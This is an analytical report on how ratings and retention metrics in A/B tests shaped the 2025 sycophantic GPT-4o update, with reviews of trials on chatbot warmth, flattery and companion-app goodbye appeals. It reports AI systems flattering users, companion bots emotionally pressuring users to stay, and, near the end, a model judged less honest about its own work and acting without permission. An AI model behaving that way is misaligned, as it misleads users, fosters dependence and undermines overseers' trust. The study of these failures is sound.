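Complaints began at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT told them they might be closer to that than they realised.

People's reactions had little time to change between the test and the launch, so a slow effect is unlikely to explain the difference. Three other explanations seem more likely. The loudest critics may not have resembled the average test user. Test users also had little reason to know they had a new version. After the launch, people could compare screenshots and bait the chatbot with absurd questions.

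Scale also helps expose rare failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that one reply in 100,000 is ridiculous enough for someone to post it online. A test with a million replies would produce ten of these, seen by users who don't know each other. A billion replies after launch would produce 10,000, enough to start a public argument.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman said the company had finished the rollback for free users and hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, Fortune reported. The update broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include the line "the assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them".

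### The return to GG

OpenAI replaced the April update with the version from late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but it was one of the latest updates that Altman complained on X had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that a sycophantic version again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

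GG, the late-March version, had also been popular, ranking second on LM Arena at its release, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025). OpenAI promised in the release notes that its replies would feel more intuitive and collaborative and contain fewer emojis. A model can evidently use fewer emojis while flattering users more, so a company that reduces the visible signs of an overeager personality may not reduce the model's tendency to agree with users.

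HH was therefore an extreme case of a tendency that earlier versions already had. In March, before HH was released to the public, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Withdrawing HH removed the most obvious flattery but left users with a version that had won approval in much the same way.

The comparison also shows a weakness in using the current version as the standard. If GG was already too sycophantic, an A/B test against it could only show how users responded to more flattery. A candidate that flattered users as much as GG would look neutral, and a less flattering one might look worse.

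### Two diagnoses

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, OpenAI explained the update's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more emphasis on a longer-term measure, whether users came back daily or weekly. They report that this had become an important measure of success by April, that HH did better on daily return, and that OpenAI gave the performance metrics more weight than the expert testers' objections. On this reading, OpenAI was looking beyond users' immediate reactions, and the longer-term measure also favoured the wrong version.

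The two diagnoses mostly concern different stages. OpenAI's fits the training, where thumbs ratings rewarded replies that people liked immediately. The Times also reports that OpenAI's internal review blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. The newspaper's reporting on return visits concerns the choice among finished versions. Training could have made the model flattering by rewarding immediate approval, and OpenAI could then have kept the flattering version because it also did well on return visits.

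Immediate approval and next-day return both favoured HH, so adding return to ratings made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The company might have noticed the problem if return had favoured another candidate. Next-day return could act as a check only if flattery put people off quickly, and the employees' account suggests that it didn't.

Lambert disagrees with people in the field who think OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. He says that leading researchers who train models' behaviour at several companies told him that retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and he attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. Both his account of the trainers and the Times's account of the product team can be true. A researcher may never think about retention, but if colleagues pass over the versions with worse retention, the versions they choose will still tend to be the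 ones that bring people back.

Some accounts describe a deliberate strategy. The Decoder, for example, reads the Times article as suggesting that OpenAI systematically optimised ChatGPT for maximum retention. The published facts support only the narrower claim that whether users returned was an important measure and that HH did well on it. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints present the sycophancy of some models as evidence of an effort to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the selection argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's intent.

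### Test length, effect sizes and habit

OpenAI has not published how long it tested HH. GG came out on March 27 and HH replaced it on April 25, so if the control group had GG, the test lasted at most about four weeks. It was probably shorter, because OpenAI also needed time to analyse the results. If the effects of flattery built up as slowly as those of content ranking on social networks, even a four-week test would have shown only about half of them.

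OpenAI has not published how much HH raised the daily return rate, and the gain could have been very small. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people. By the rule of thumb for sample size, a test with two groups of that size could reliably detect a gain of about 0.3 percentage points from a base of 40%. The employees said people were "more likely" to return, which would be true of a gain that small or one ten times larger.

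The public also doesn't know how the other finalists performed or how much they flattered users, so it can't tell how much selection added to the sycophancy that training had already produced. If a more restrained candidate came a close second, OpenAI could have chosen it with little loss in measured performance. If all the finalists were equally sycophantic, the problem came almost entirely from training, and choosing a different one would not have helped.

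These gaps leave it unclear whether habit played a role. People in the test might have returned the next day because HH was more useful, because they were curious about its new personality, because they enjoyed the praise, or because they were forming a habit. To distinguish these reasons, OpenAI would have needed to see whether the gain lasted and what people did after they went back to another version. The public had HH for only about three and a half days, too short a time for the launch to show much about habits.

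GPT-4o as a whole offers better evidence of attachment. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. When OpenAI announced the model's final retirement in early 2026, it said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which could mean hundreds of thousands of people. That share probably understates attachment among people who knew the model well, since free users could no longer choose it. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from a campaign to keep the model.

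People who join a campaign are not typical users, but their attachment shows that some people formed a lasting bond with GPT-4o. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's A/B tests favoured versions that encouraged this bond. Many of these people had probably used several versions over more than a year, and nobody outside the company can match the bond to a particular version or test.

OpenAI's internal records might resolve some of these questions. In June 2026, investigators from 42 US states demanded documents about ChatGPT's sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The most useful records would be the daily return figures for HH, GG and the rejected finalists on each day of the test.

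## What weeks of use do to users

Trials that follow people for several weeks suggest that users can tire of a pleasing assistant or come to depend on it. The release of HH was too brief to show either effect.

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. For example, a gambler may keep going back to a game that is no longer much fun.

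A thumbs-up just after a reply mostly measures liking. Retention is closer to a measure of wanting, because the person has to decide to open the app again, although people also return because they have another task, such as writing a letter. If liking and wanting change differently over weeks of use, a company that selects versions by ratings will reward different behaviour from one that selects by retention.

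### A trial with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend while changing as little else as possible.

The researchers used Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and found a direction in its internal activations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding a multiple of this direction while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting one makes it colder. The trial used five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 being the ordinary model. At the warm end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have life experience and showed personal interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and distant.

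Flattery increased with warmth. The score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a warmth setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial's results are therefore relevant to flattery, although the trial can't separate its effects from those of the rest of the friendly manner.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings and asked them to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed their own emotional lives or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

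The researchers randomised warm and cold settings within each group, but they recruited the month-long and single-session groups separately, so comparisons between a month of chats and a single session are not randomised.

### Enjoyment fades

Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100 after every chat and answered questions about attachment at the end of each week. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

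| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | None |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm settings |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with warm settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |

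A novelty effect seems to explain only part of the narrowing gap in the first row. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired of them, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 as people came to appreciate them.

A company that ran this comparison for one week would have recorded an average gap of about 10 points over the five sessions, two and a half times the gap in the twentieth session. It would have picked the same winner but overestimated how much users would keep enjoying it.

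Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout. A company that asked users only whether the assistant was helpful would have had no reason to prefer the warm version, but one that asked whether they liked it would have. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between finding an assistant helpful and liking it.

Ratings peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and dropped at +1, perhaps because people find an effusive machine uncomfortable. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were steadily warmer. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.28, so on these figures a company that selected by ratings would keep adding warmth for a while and then stop.

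Participants clearly noticed that the assistant remembered earlier chats, but its memory had almost no effect on these ratings. Memory might matter more over months, or when people use an assistant for their own projects.

### Attachment grows

Wanting changed differently. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by asking people each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all five settings, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

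Attachment rose at every setting, so an A/B test would miss most of the rise because people in the control group would grow attached too. Warmth added a small amount, 0.6 points a week for each full step on the steering scale, and this effect was only just statistically significant.

Reporting sadness takes no effort, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the chats ending than the others had, 65.6 points against 35.9.

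Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting but also common at the coldest, and on average warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

After a month of chats, the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. If the rate after a month was 44%, the single-session rate was about 28%. This is the one comparison without random assignment, so people who stayed for a month of daily chats may differ from those who signed up for a single session.

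The evidence on future demand is stronger because it is randomised. After a month with a warm version, people said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship. A single session had no such effect a month later. The question was about AI companions in general, so some of this demand could go to a competitor.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

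| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. That probably overstates the evidence, because people were grouped only by whether each trend went up or down, however slightly. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would be in that group. The 23% is lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together.

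Comparing randomly assigned settings is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person ended up wanting it more and liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when people discussed emotional matters with a warm version instead of debating policy with a cold one. Most people in such a trial will not develop this pattern, but a product with hundreds of millions of users could produce it in many people.

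The trial did not measure whether people would have come back on their own. The researchers paid participants by the hour to chat on a schedule, with a bonus for completing each week. At the end, 91% of those who started were still taking part, far more than a real assistant would retain. The sadness, the goodbyes and the stated intentions are still reasons to expect users of a warm version to return more often.

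### Wellbeing and time spent

If users' growing attachment reflected a beneficial relationship, their wellbeing should have improved. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error ±0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04, also not significant.

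Warm versions did lift people's mood during a chat, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than its manner. After a month, people assigned to discuss their emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to policy debates. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional chats may have been more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, though the comparison with the single-session group was not randomised.

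A trial of the general population also says little about the vulnerable people behind the reported crises among ChatGPT users.

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, this time with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

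In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This widely repeated finding is a correlation, because the researchers set only a minimum daily time and participants chose how far to exceed it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely or dependent each person was at the first measurement, but someone whose month was going badly might both chat more and end it lonelier.

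Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all groups. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because the trial had no group without one, and holidays or the season could have caused both.

The differences between assigned groups are better evidence. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Part of the gap between voice and text may be because speech is slower than reading. That is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two voices, which suggests that an expressive manner keeps people talking about 11% longer.

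Yet users of the engaging voice, the version people used most, ended up less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, at least at typical levels of use. The voices' advantage over text shrank among heavy users. The comparison also adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself affected, so it is weaker evidence than a simple difference between randomly assigned groups.

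The trial offers little evidence of a growing habit, since average daily use stayed close to 5.3 minutes throughout the four weeks. But participants had agreed to a target of five minutes a day, and most probably stopped once they reached it.

### Flattery and the intention to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The paper then reports three randomised experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, in which people said whether they would go back to a flattering chatbot.

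In the most realistic experiment, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone in their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable.

| Outcome in the live chat | Flattering version compared with the disapproving one |
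|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |

In the other two experiments, people read a description of a conflict and a reply to it. The effects were in the same direction, and those on people's judgement were larger.

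People gave higher ratings to the version that left them less willing to apologise, and they were also more likely to say they would use it again. If people act on those intentions, a company would not avoid the problem by replacing ratings with retention. At OpenAI, HH had done better on both measures.

Cheng and colleagues asked users about their intentions minutes after a single conversation, so it is doubtful that those intentions would last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm chatbot's appeal was greatest in the first session, and it had lost more than half its lead by the twentieth. An intention formed after one chat is likely to be affected by the same early enthusiasm.

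The comparison also had no neutral version. People may have preferred the flattering chatbot because they enjoy praise, or because they dislike a machine telling them that they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, perhaps because the alternative was a standard assistant, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation. Both findings fit the curve that Kirk and colleagues found for warmth, in which people prefer a moderate amount to either extreme. By the same pattern, people would like an agreeable assistant more than a harsh or gushing one.

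### Appeals when the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, sometimes try more openly to influence whether users leave or return. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in short chats, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

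The audit measured how common the appeals are but not whether they work, so the researchers tested them in randomised experiments. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals copied from real apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app containing one of these lines and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

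| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five appeals kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. Hinting at one more thing to say worked best, increasing messages more than 14-fold and time spent from 16 seconds to 98. People who stayed did not report enjoying it more. They stayed out of curiosity or, with the pushier lines, to object. In three-quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

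Every one of these lines would win an A/B test that measured conversation length. Suppose ordinary conversations last 15 minutes and users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, the range De Freitas and colleagues found in real chat logs. The 82 extra seconds from the curiosity hook would raise average conversation length by 1 to 2%. Most changes that companies test have a smaller effect, and a large test would detect this one in days.

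A company that checked whether people came back might drop the cruder appeals, because grabbing the user's arm, pleading and demanding an answer all significantly raised the intention to quit. The curiosity hook, which increased immediate engagement the most, did not raise the intention to quit. A company could adopt it with good results on both measures, even though it works by delaying people who have said they want to go.

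In both experiments, people reported their intention to quit after reading about an imaginary app. Nobody had a real account to quit, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone returned the next day.

### How present use raises later use

The trials of chatbots did not measure habit formation, but economists have measured it for phone apps. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time over three weeks.

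While the payments lasted, the paid group used these apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes in the next three. Because assignment was random and the payments had ended, the earlier reduction must have caused the remaining difference.

The researchers describe this with a habit stock s, which accumulates from past use:

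s(t+1) = ρ × (s(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is use per day in period t, each period lasts three weeks, and ρ is the share of the stock that survives into the next period. In the simplest version of their model, present use then depends on the stock:

x(t) = λ × s(t) + b(t)

The term b(t) is how much the person would use the apps without a habit, given the apps' appeal, their price and the temptation of the moment, and λ is how much each minute in the stock adds to present use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate ρ at about 0.30 and λ at about 1.15.

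An extra minute a day for three weeks therefore adds about 0.34 minutes a day (1.15 × 0.30) over the next three weeks. Over the three weeks after that, it adds 0.10 minutes a day directly, or 0.22 including the effect of the extra use in between. These figures closely match the experiment, where 19 and 12 minutes are 34% and 21% of 56.

The same formulas give the effect of a new app version that permanently raises the app's basic appeal enough to add one minute of use a day.

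| Weeks since the change | Extra use per day |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.00 minutes |
| 4 to 6 | 1.34 minutes |
| 7 to 9 | 1.57 minutes |
| 10 to 12 | 1.71 minutes |
| Eventually | 1.96 minutes |

Habit roughly doubles the long-run effect, and a three-week test measures only half of it. The gap between the measured effect and the long-run effect then halves about every 33 days, close to the one-month figure workshop participants gave for changes to content ranking on social networks. If assistants behaved like these apps, a small lead in use after two weeks would typically grow even if the product did not improve further.

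One result from the same experiment counts against this projection. The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting their own time limits, which cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. According to the formulas, the reduction should have grown as the old habit wore off, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than the habit did.

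An assistant may also be less habit-forming than a social feed. Someone who opens an assistant to translate a contract has little reason to open it again until the next contract. Kirk and colleagues' results on emotional conversations suggest that it may be more habit-forming for someone who talks to it every evening. Neither their trial nor Fang and colleagues' can be used to estimate ρ and λ for assistants, because both set how much participants used the assistant.

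In economic models, forming a habit can be sensible because practice makes an activity more rewarding, as with learning an instrument. Allcott and colleagues' definition of digital addiction also requires a self-control problem, meaning that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. They found good evidence of this, since 78% of people offered the limits were still using ones strict enough to matter in the final weeks. They estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of the time participants spent on these apps.

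Their full model includes another number, φ, for how past use directly affects a person's wellbeing. In the simplest version, people choose today's use without considering its later effects, so φ doesn't affect how much they use an app. Two apps with the same ρ and λ would then produce identical records of use, even if one left its users better off and the other worse. The researchers could not estimate φ from their data, and a company could not learn it from retention either.

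Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back, and in surveys those people scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

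## How launch decisions are made

Evidence that a version harms its users can stop a release only if the launch rule takes it into account. Companies seldom publish their rules, but Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe Spotify's in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. They note that the reasoning behind launch decisions is rarely transparent and often differs between teams in a large company.

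### Forms of launch rule

Under the simplest rule, the company releases the version that scores best on a single metric. The metric can combine several outcomes with fixed weights, so that a gain in return visits can offset a small loss in ratings. Staff then argue about the weights once rather than about every result. But Schultzberg and colleagues point out that agreeing on such a metric takes long research, that experimenters may struggle to interpret a complicated one, and that it usually leaves out some of the things a change shouldn't make worse.

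Spotify's testing software recommends a release only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric passes. A guardrail passes when the data rule out a fall larger than an agreed margin. In one example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, so that music can't grow at the expense of podcasts. The software also checks for a significant worsening in any metric, including the share of users whose app crashes. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) sets out much the same rule.

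A company can also let expert testers veto a release, or block one that fails a safety test, whatever the metrics show. In the invented example below, a company compares three candidates with the current version, and each launch rule leads to a different release.

| Version | Thumbs-up | Return in days 8 to 14 | Expert testers | Launch rule that releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 points | −0.3 points | No objection | Highest thumbs-up |
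| Y | +2 points | +0.3 points | Too eager to agree | Highest thumbs-up, unless fewer users return |
| Z | +1 point | +0.1 points | No objection | The same, with a veto for testers |

Adding the limit on return visits makes the company consider longer-term effects, but it also leads the company to launch the version that flatters people instead of X, since the limit measures only return visits.

Each guardrail also makes it harder to release a good version. Suppose a change helps users, does no harm, and has to pass one success test and four guardrail tests. If each test has an 80% chance of giving the right answer and the tests are independent, the change will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to about 80% requires a 96% chance on each test and about 75% more users. A company that is short of users for its tests therefore has a reason to keep few guardrails.

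Limits that compare each new version with the current one can also let a trait creep upwards. If a company allows each version to flatter users in up to one percentage point more replies than the last, ten releases could add several points without breaking the rule. Spotify's extra check for any significant worsening would reduce the problem, and a fixed ceiling, such as flattery in no more than 10% of replies, would remove it.

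The strength of a veto depends on who can overrule it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The group is therefore an influential adviser, but the leaders hold the veto. The expert testers who doubted the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had less formal standing than the advisory group.

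### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

Limits on engagement losses can block a change that helps users. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes one such case, based on internal documents and interviews.

Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then moved those posts lower in the news feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often people opened Facebook, a metric called sessions.

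An internal summary said the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team ran a second experiment that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the Times had no authority over decisions. According to the summary, the fall in sessions led the team to weaken the change, but Facebook still released a version that demoted harmful posts. The summary therefore does not fully support the claim that Facebook chose engagement over users.

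Sessions measure whether people come back, so Facebook was looking beyond their reaction to a single post. It also had direct evidence of what users thought of the content, but it still limited how far it acted on that evidence according to the effect on return visits. A short test may have exaggerated the drop in engagement, as one did when YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower.

Giving people a veto doesn't guarantee that they will use it for users' benefit. Policy executives at Facebook rejected a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, according to two people familiar with the discussions, because they feared it would mostly notify people who had shared right-wing misinformation. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed the account and said the tool was less effective than the company had hoped.

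Facebook's leaders briefly put judgement first after the November 2020 presidential election, when Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to scores for the quality of news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep the calmer feed, even though nobody knew how it would affect time spent. Rosen said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

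In May 2025, four days after it began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it decides on launches. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would formally count as reasons to block a release. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would also require explicit approval of the model's behaviour before each launch.

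OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, an early phase in which volunteers could try a model and comment on it. Volunteers know they have a new model, so they might notice problems that ordinary test users ignore. They are also likely to be more enthusiastic about ChatGPT than most people, so they are an imperfect guide to how everyone else would react.

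These commitments would have given OpenAI grounds to hold back the April update. But they don't specify who decides, how much flattery is too much, or how many testers must express unease to stop a launch. A manager weighing "both quantitative and qualitative signals" could still conclude that a strong A/B result outweighs a vague complaint.

The order of the checks may matter as much as the wording. In April, OpenAI already had favourable results from users when it considered its testers' doubts. The new policy says hands-on testing should count for more before any user gets the model. A tester who objects then doesn't have to argue against a rise in return visits, because the company hasn't measured one yet.

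### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major new ChatGPT model after these commitments. OpenAI had trained it to be less sycophantic and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

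OpenAI's judgement about how an assistant should behave shaped the product it launched as GPT-5. Whether that judgement overrode any metric is less clear, because the published accounts don't show how GPT-5 affected return visits before release. If the model did well on return visits too, OpenAI didn't have to choose between its judgement and that metric.

After GPT-5 launched, users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. One told Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

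OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because a group of customers protested, and no A/B test was involved. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company kept its original decision for most people, since GPT-5 remained the default and only paying users could switch back.

OpenAI said these users' feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Adjustable warmth lets each user make part of the choice between versions, and users will probably pick the manner they enjoy. A company can then keep a restrained default and still give each person as much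 flattery as they ask for.

### The growth target and the December memo

The pressure to raise usage increased in the same month. In the message introducing the target of 5% more daily active users, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

A target like this changes which test results staff hope for, though it doesn't decide any particular launch. If each successful test raised DAU by 0.3%, a team would need 17 successes in less than three months to gain 5%. Versions that get more users to return each day then become scarce and valuable, and an expert tester who objects to one is asking colleagues to give up visible progress toward the goal.

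OpenAI kept working on safety after setting the target. Also in October, it said it had changed GPT-5 so that 65% fewer replies broke its detailed guidance on mental health. Neither the Times nor the Wall Street Journal identifies a version that OpenAI released against expert advice to reach the 5% target. The episode is good evidence that metrics mattered to the company's leaders, but weaker evidence of how they settled any conflict between metrics and safety.

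In early December Altman declared a "code red". The Wall Street Journal obtained details of his memo, in which he told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (report reproduced in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*).

User signals include one-click ratings and choices between two replies, the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that some colleagues had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. One of them called the rise in daily active users from using the signals "a 'wow' bump". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on them showed little improvement on OpenAI's own science and reasoning tests but did far better than expected on LM Arena.

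The memo mainly concerned training, so it affected which candidates would reach the launch decision. It treated users' immediate approval as a way to increase daily use. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training after April so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and a spokeswoman said it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. By that account, the safeguards stayed in place while the company relied more heavily on the signals they were meant to limit.

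Executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, which was due that week. The employees had asked for more time to improve the model, according to people familiar with the matter. The dispute suggests that competition could outweigh staff judgement about whether a model was ready. But the employees' reported concern was quality in general, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to block releases over behaviour.

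### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When Altman brought the model back the previous August, he said the company would watch its usage to decide when to retire it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The main reason OpenAI gave in January was also usage, since only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The company also thought its newer models now offered the warmth people had missed.

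Quiroz-Gutierrez put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If it refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it is 800,000. Many of them protested, and some tried to build their own copies of the model from its output, using OpenAI's developer service. A user count gives equal weight to someone who opens a model out of curiosity and someone who would grieve to lose it.

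OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o can't show whether metrics or judgement had more influence, because both favoured retirement. Low usage gave the company a simple reason to drop the model, but it already had others, including lawsuits over the model's effects. The company's announcement didn't mention sycophancy or harm. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

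### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's clearest use of a veto came in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

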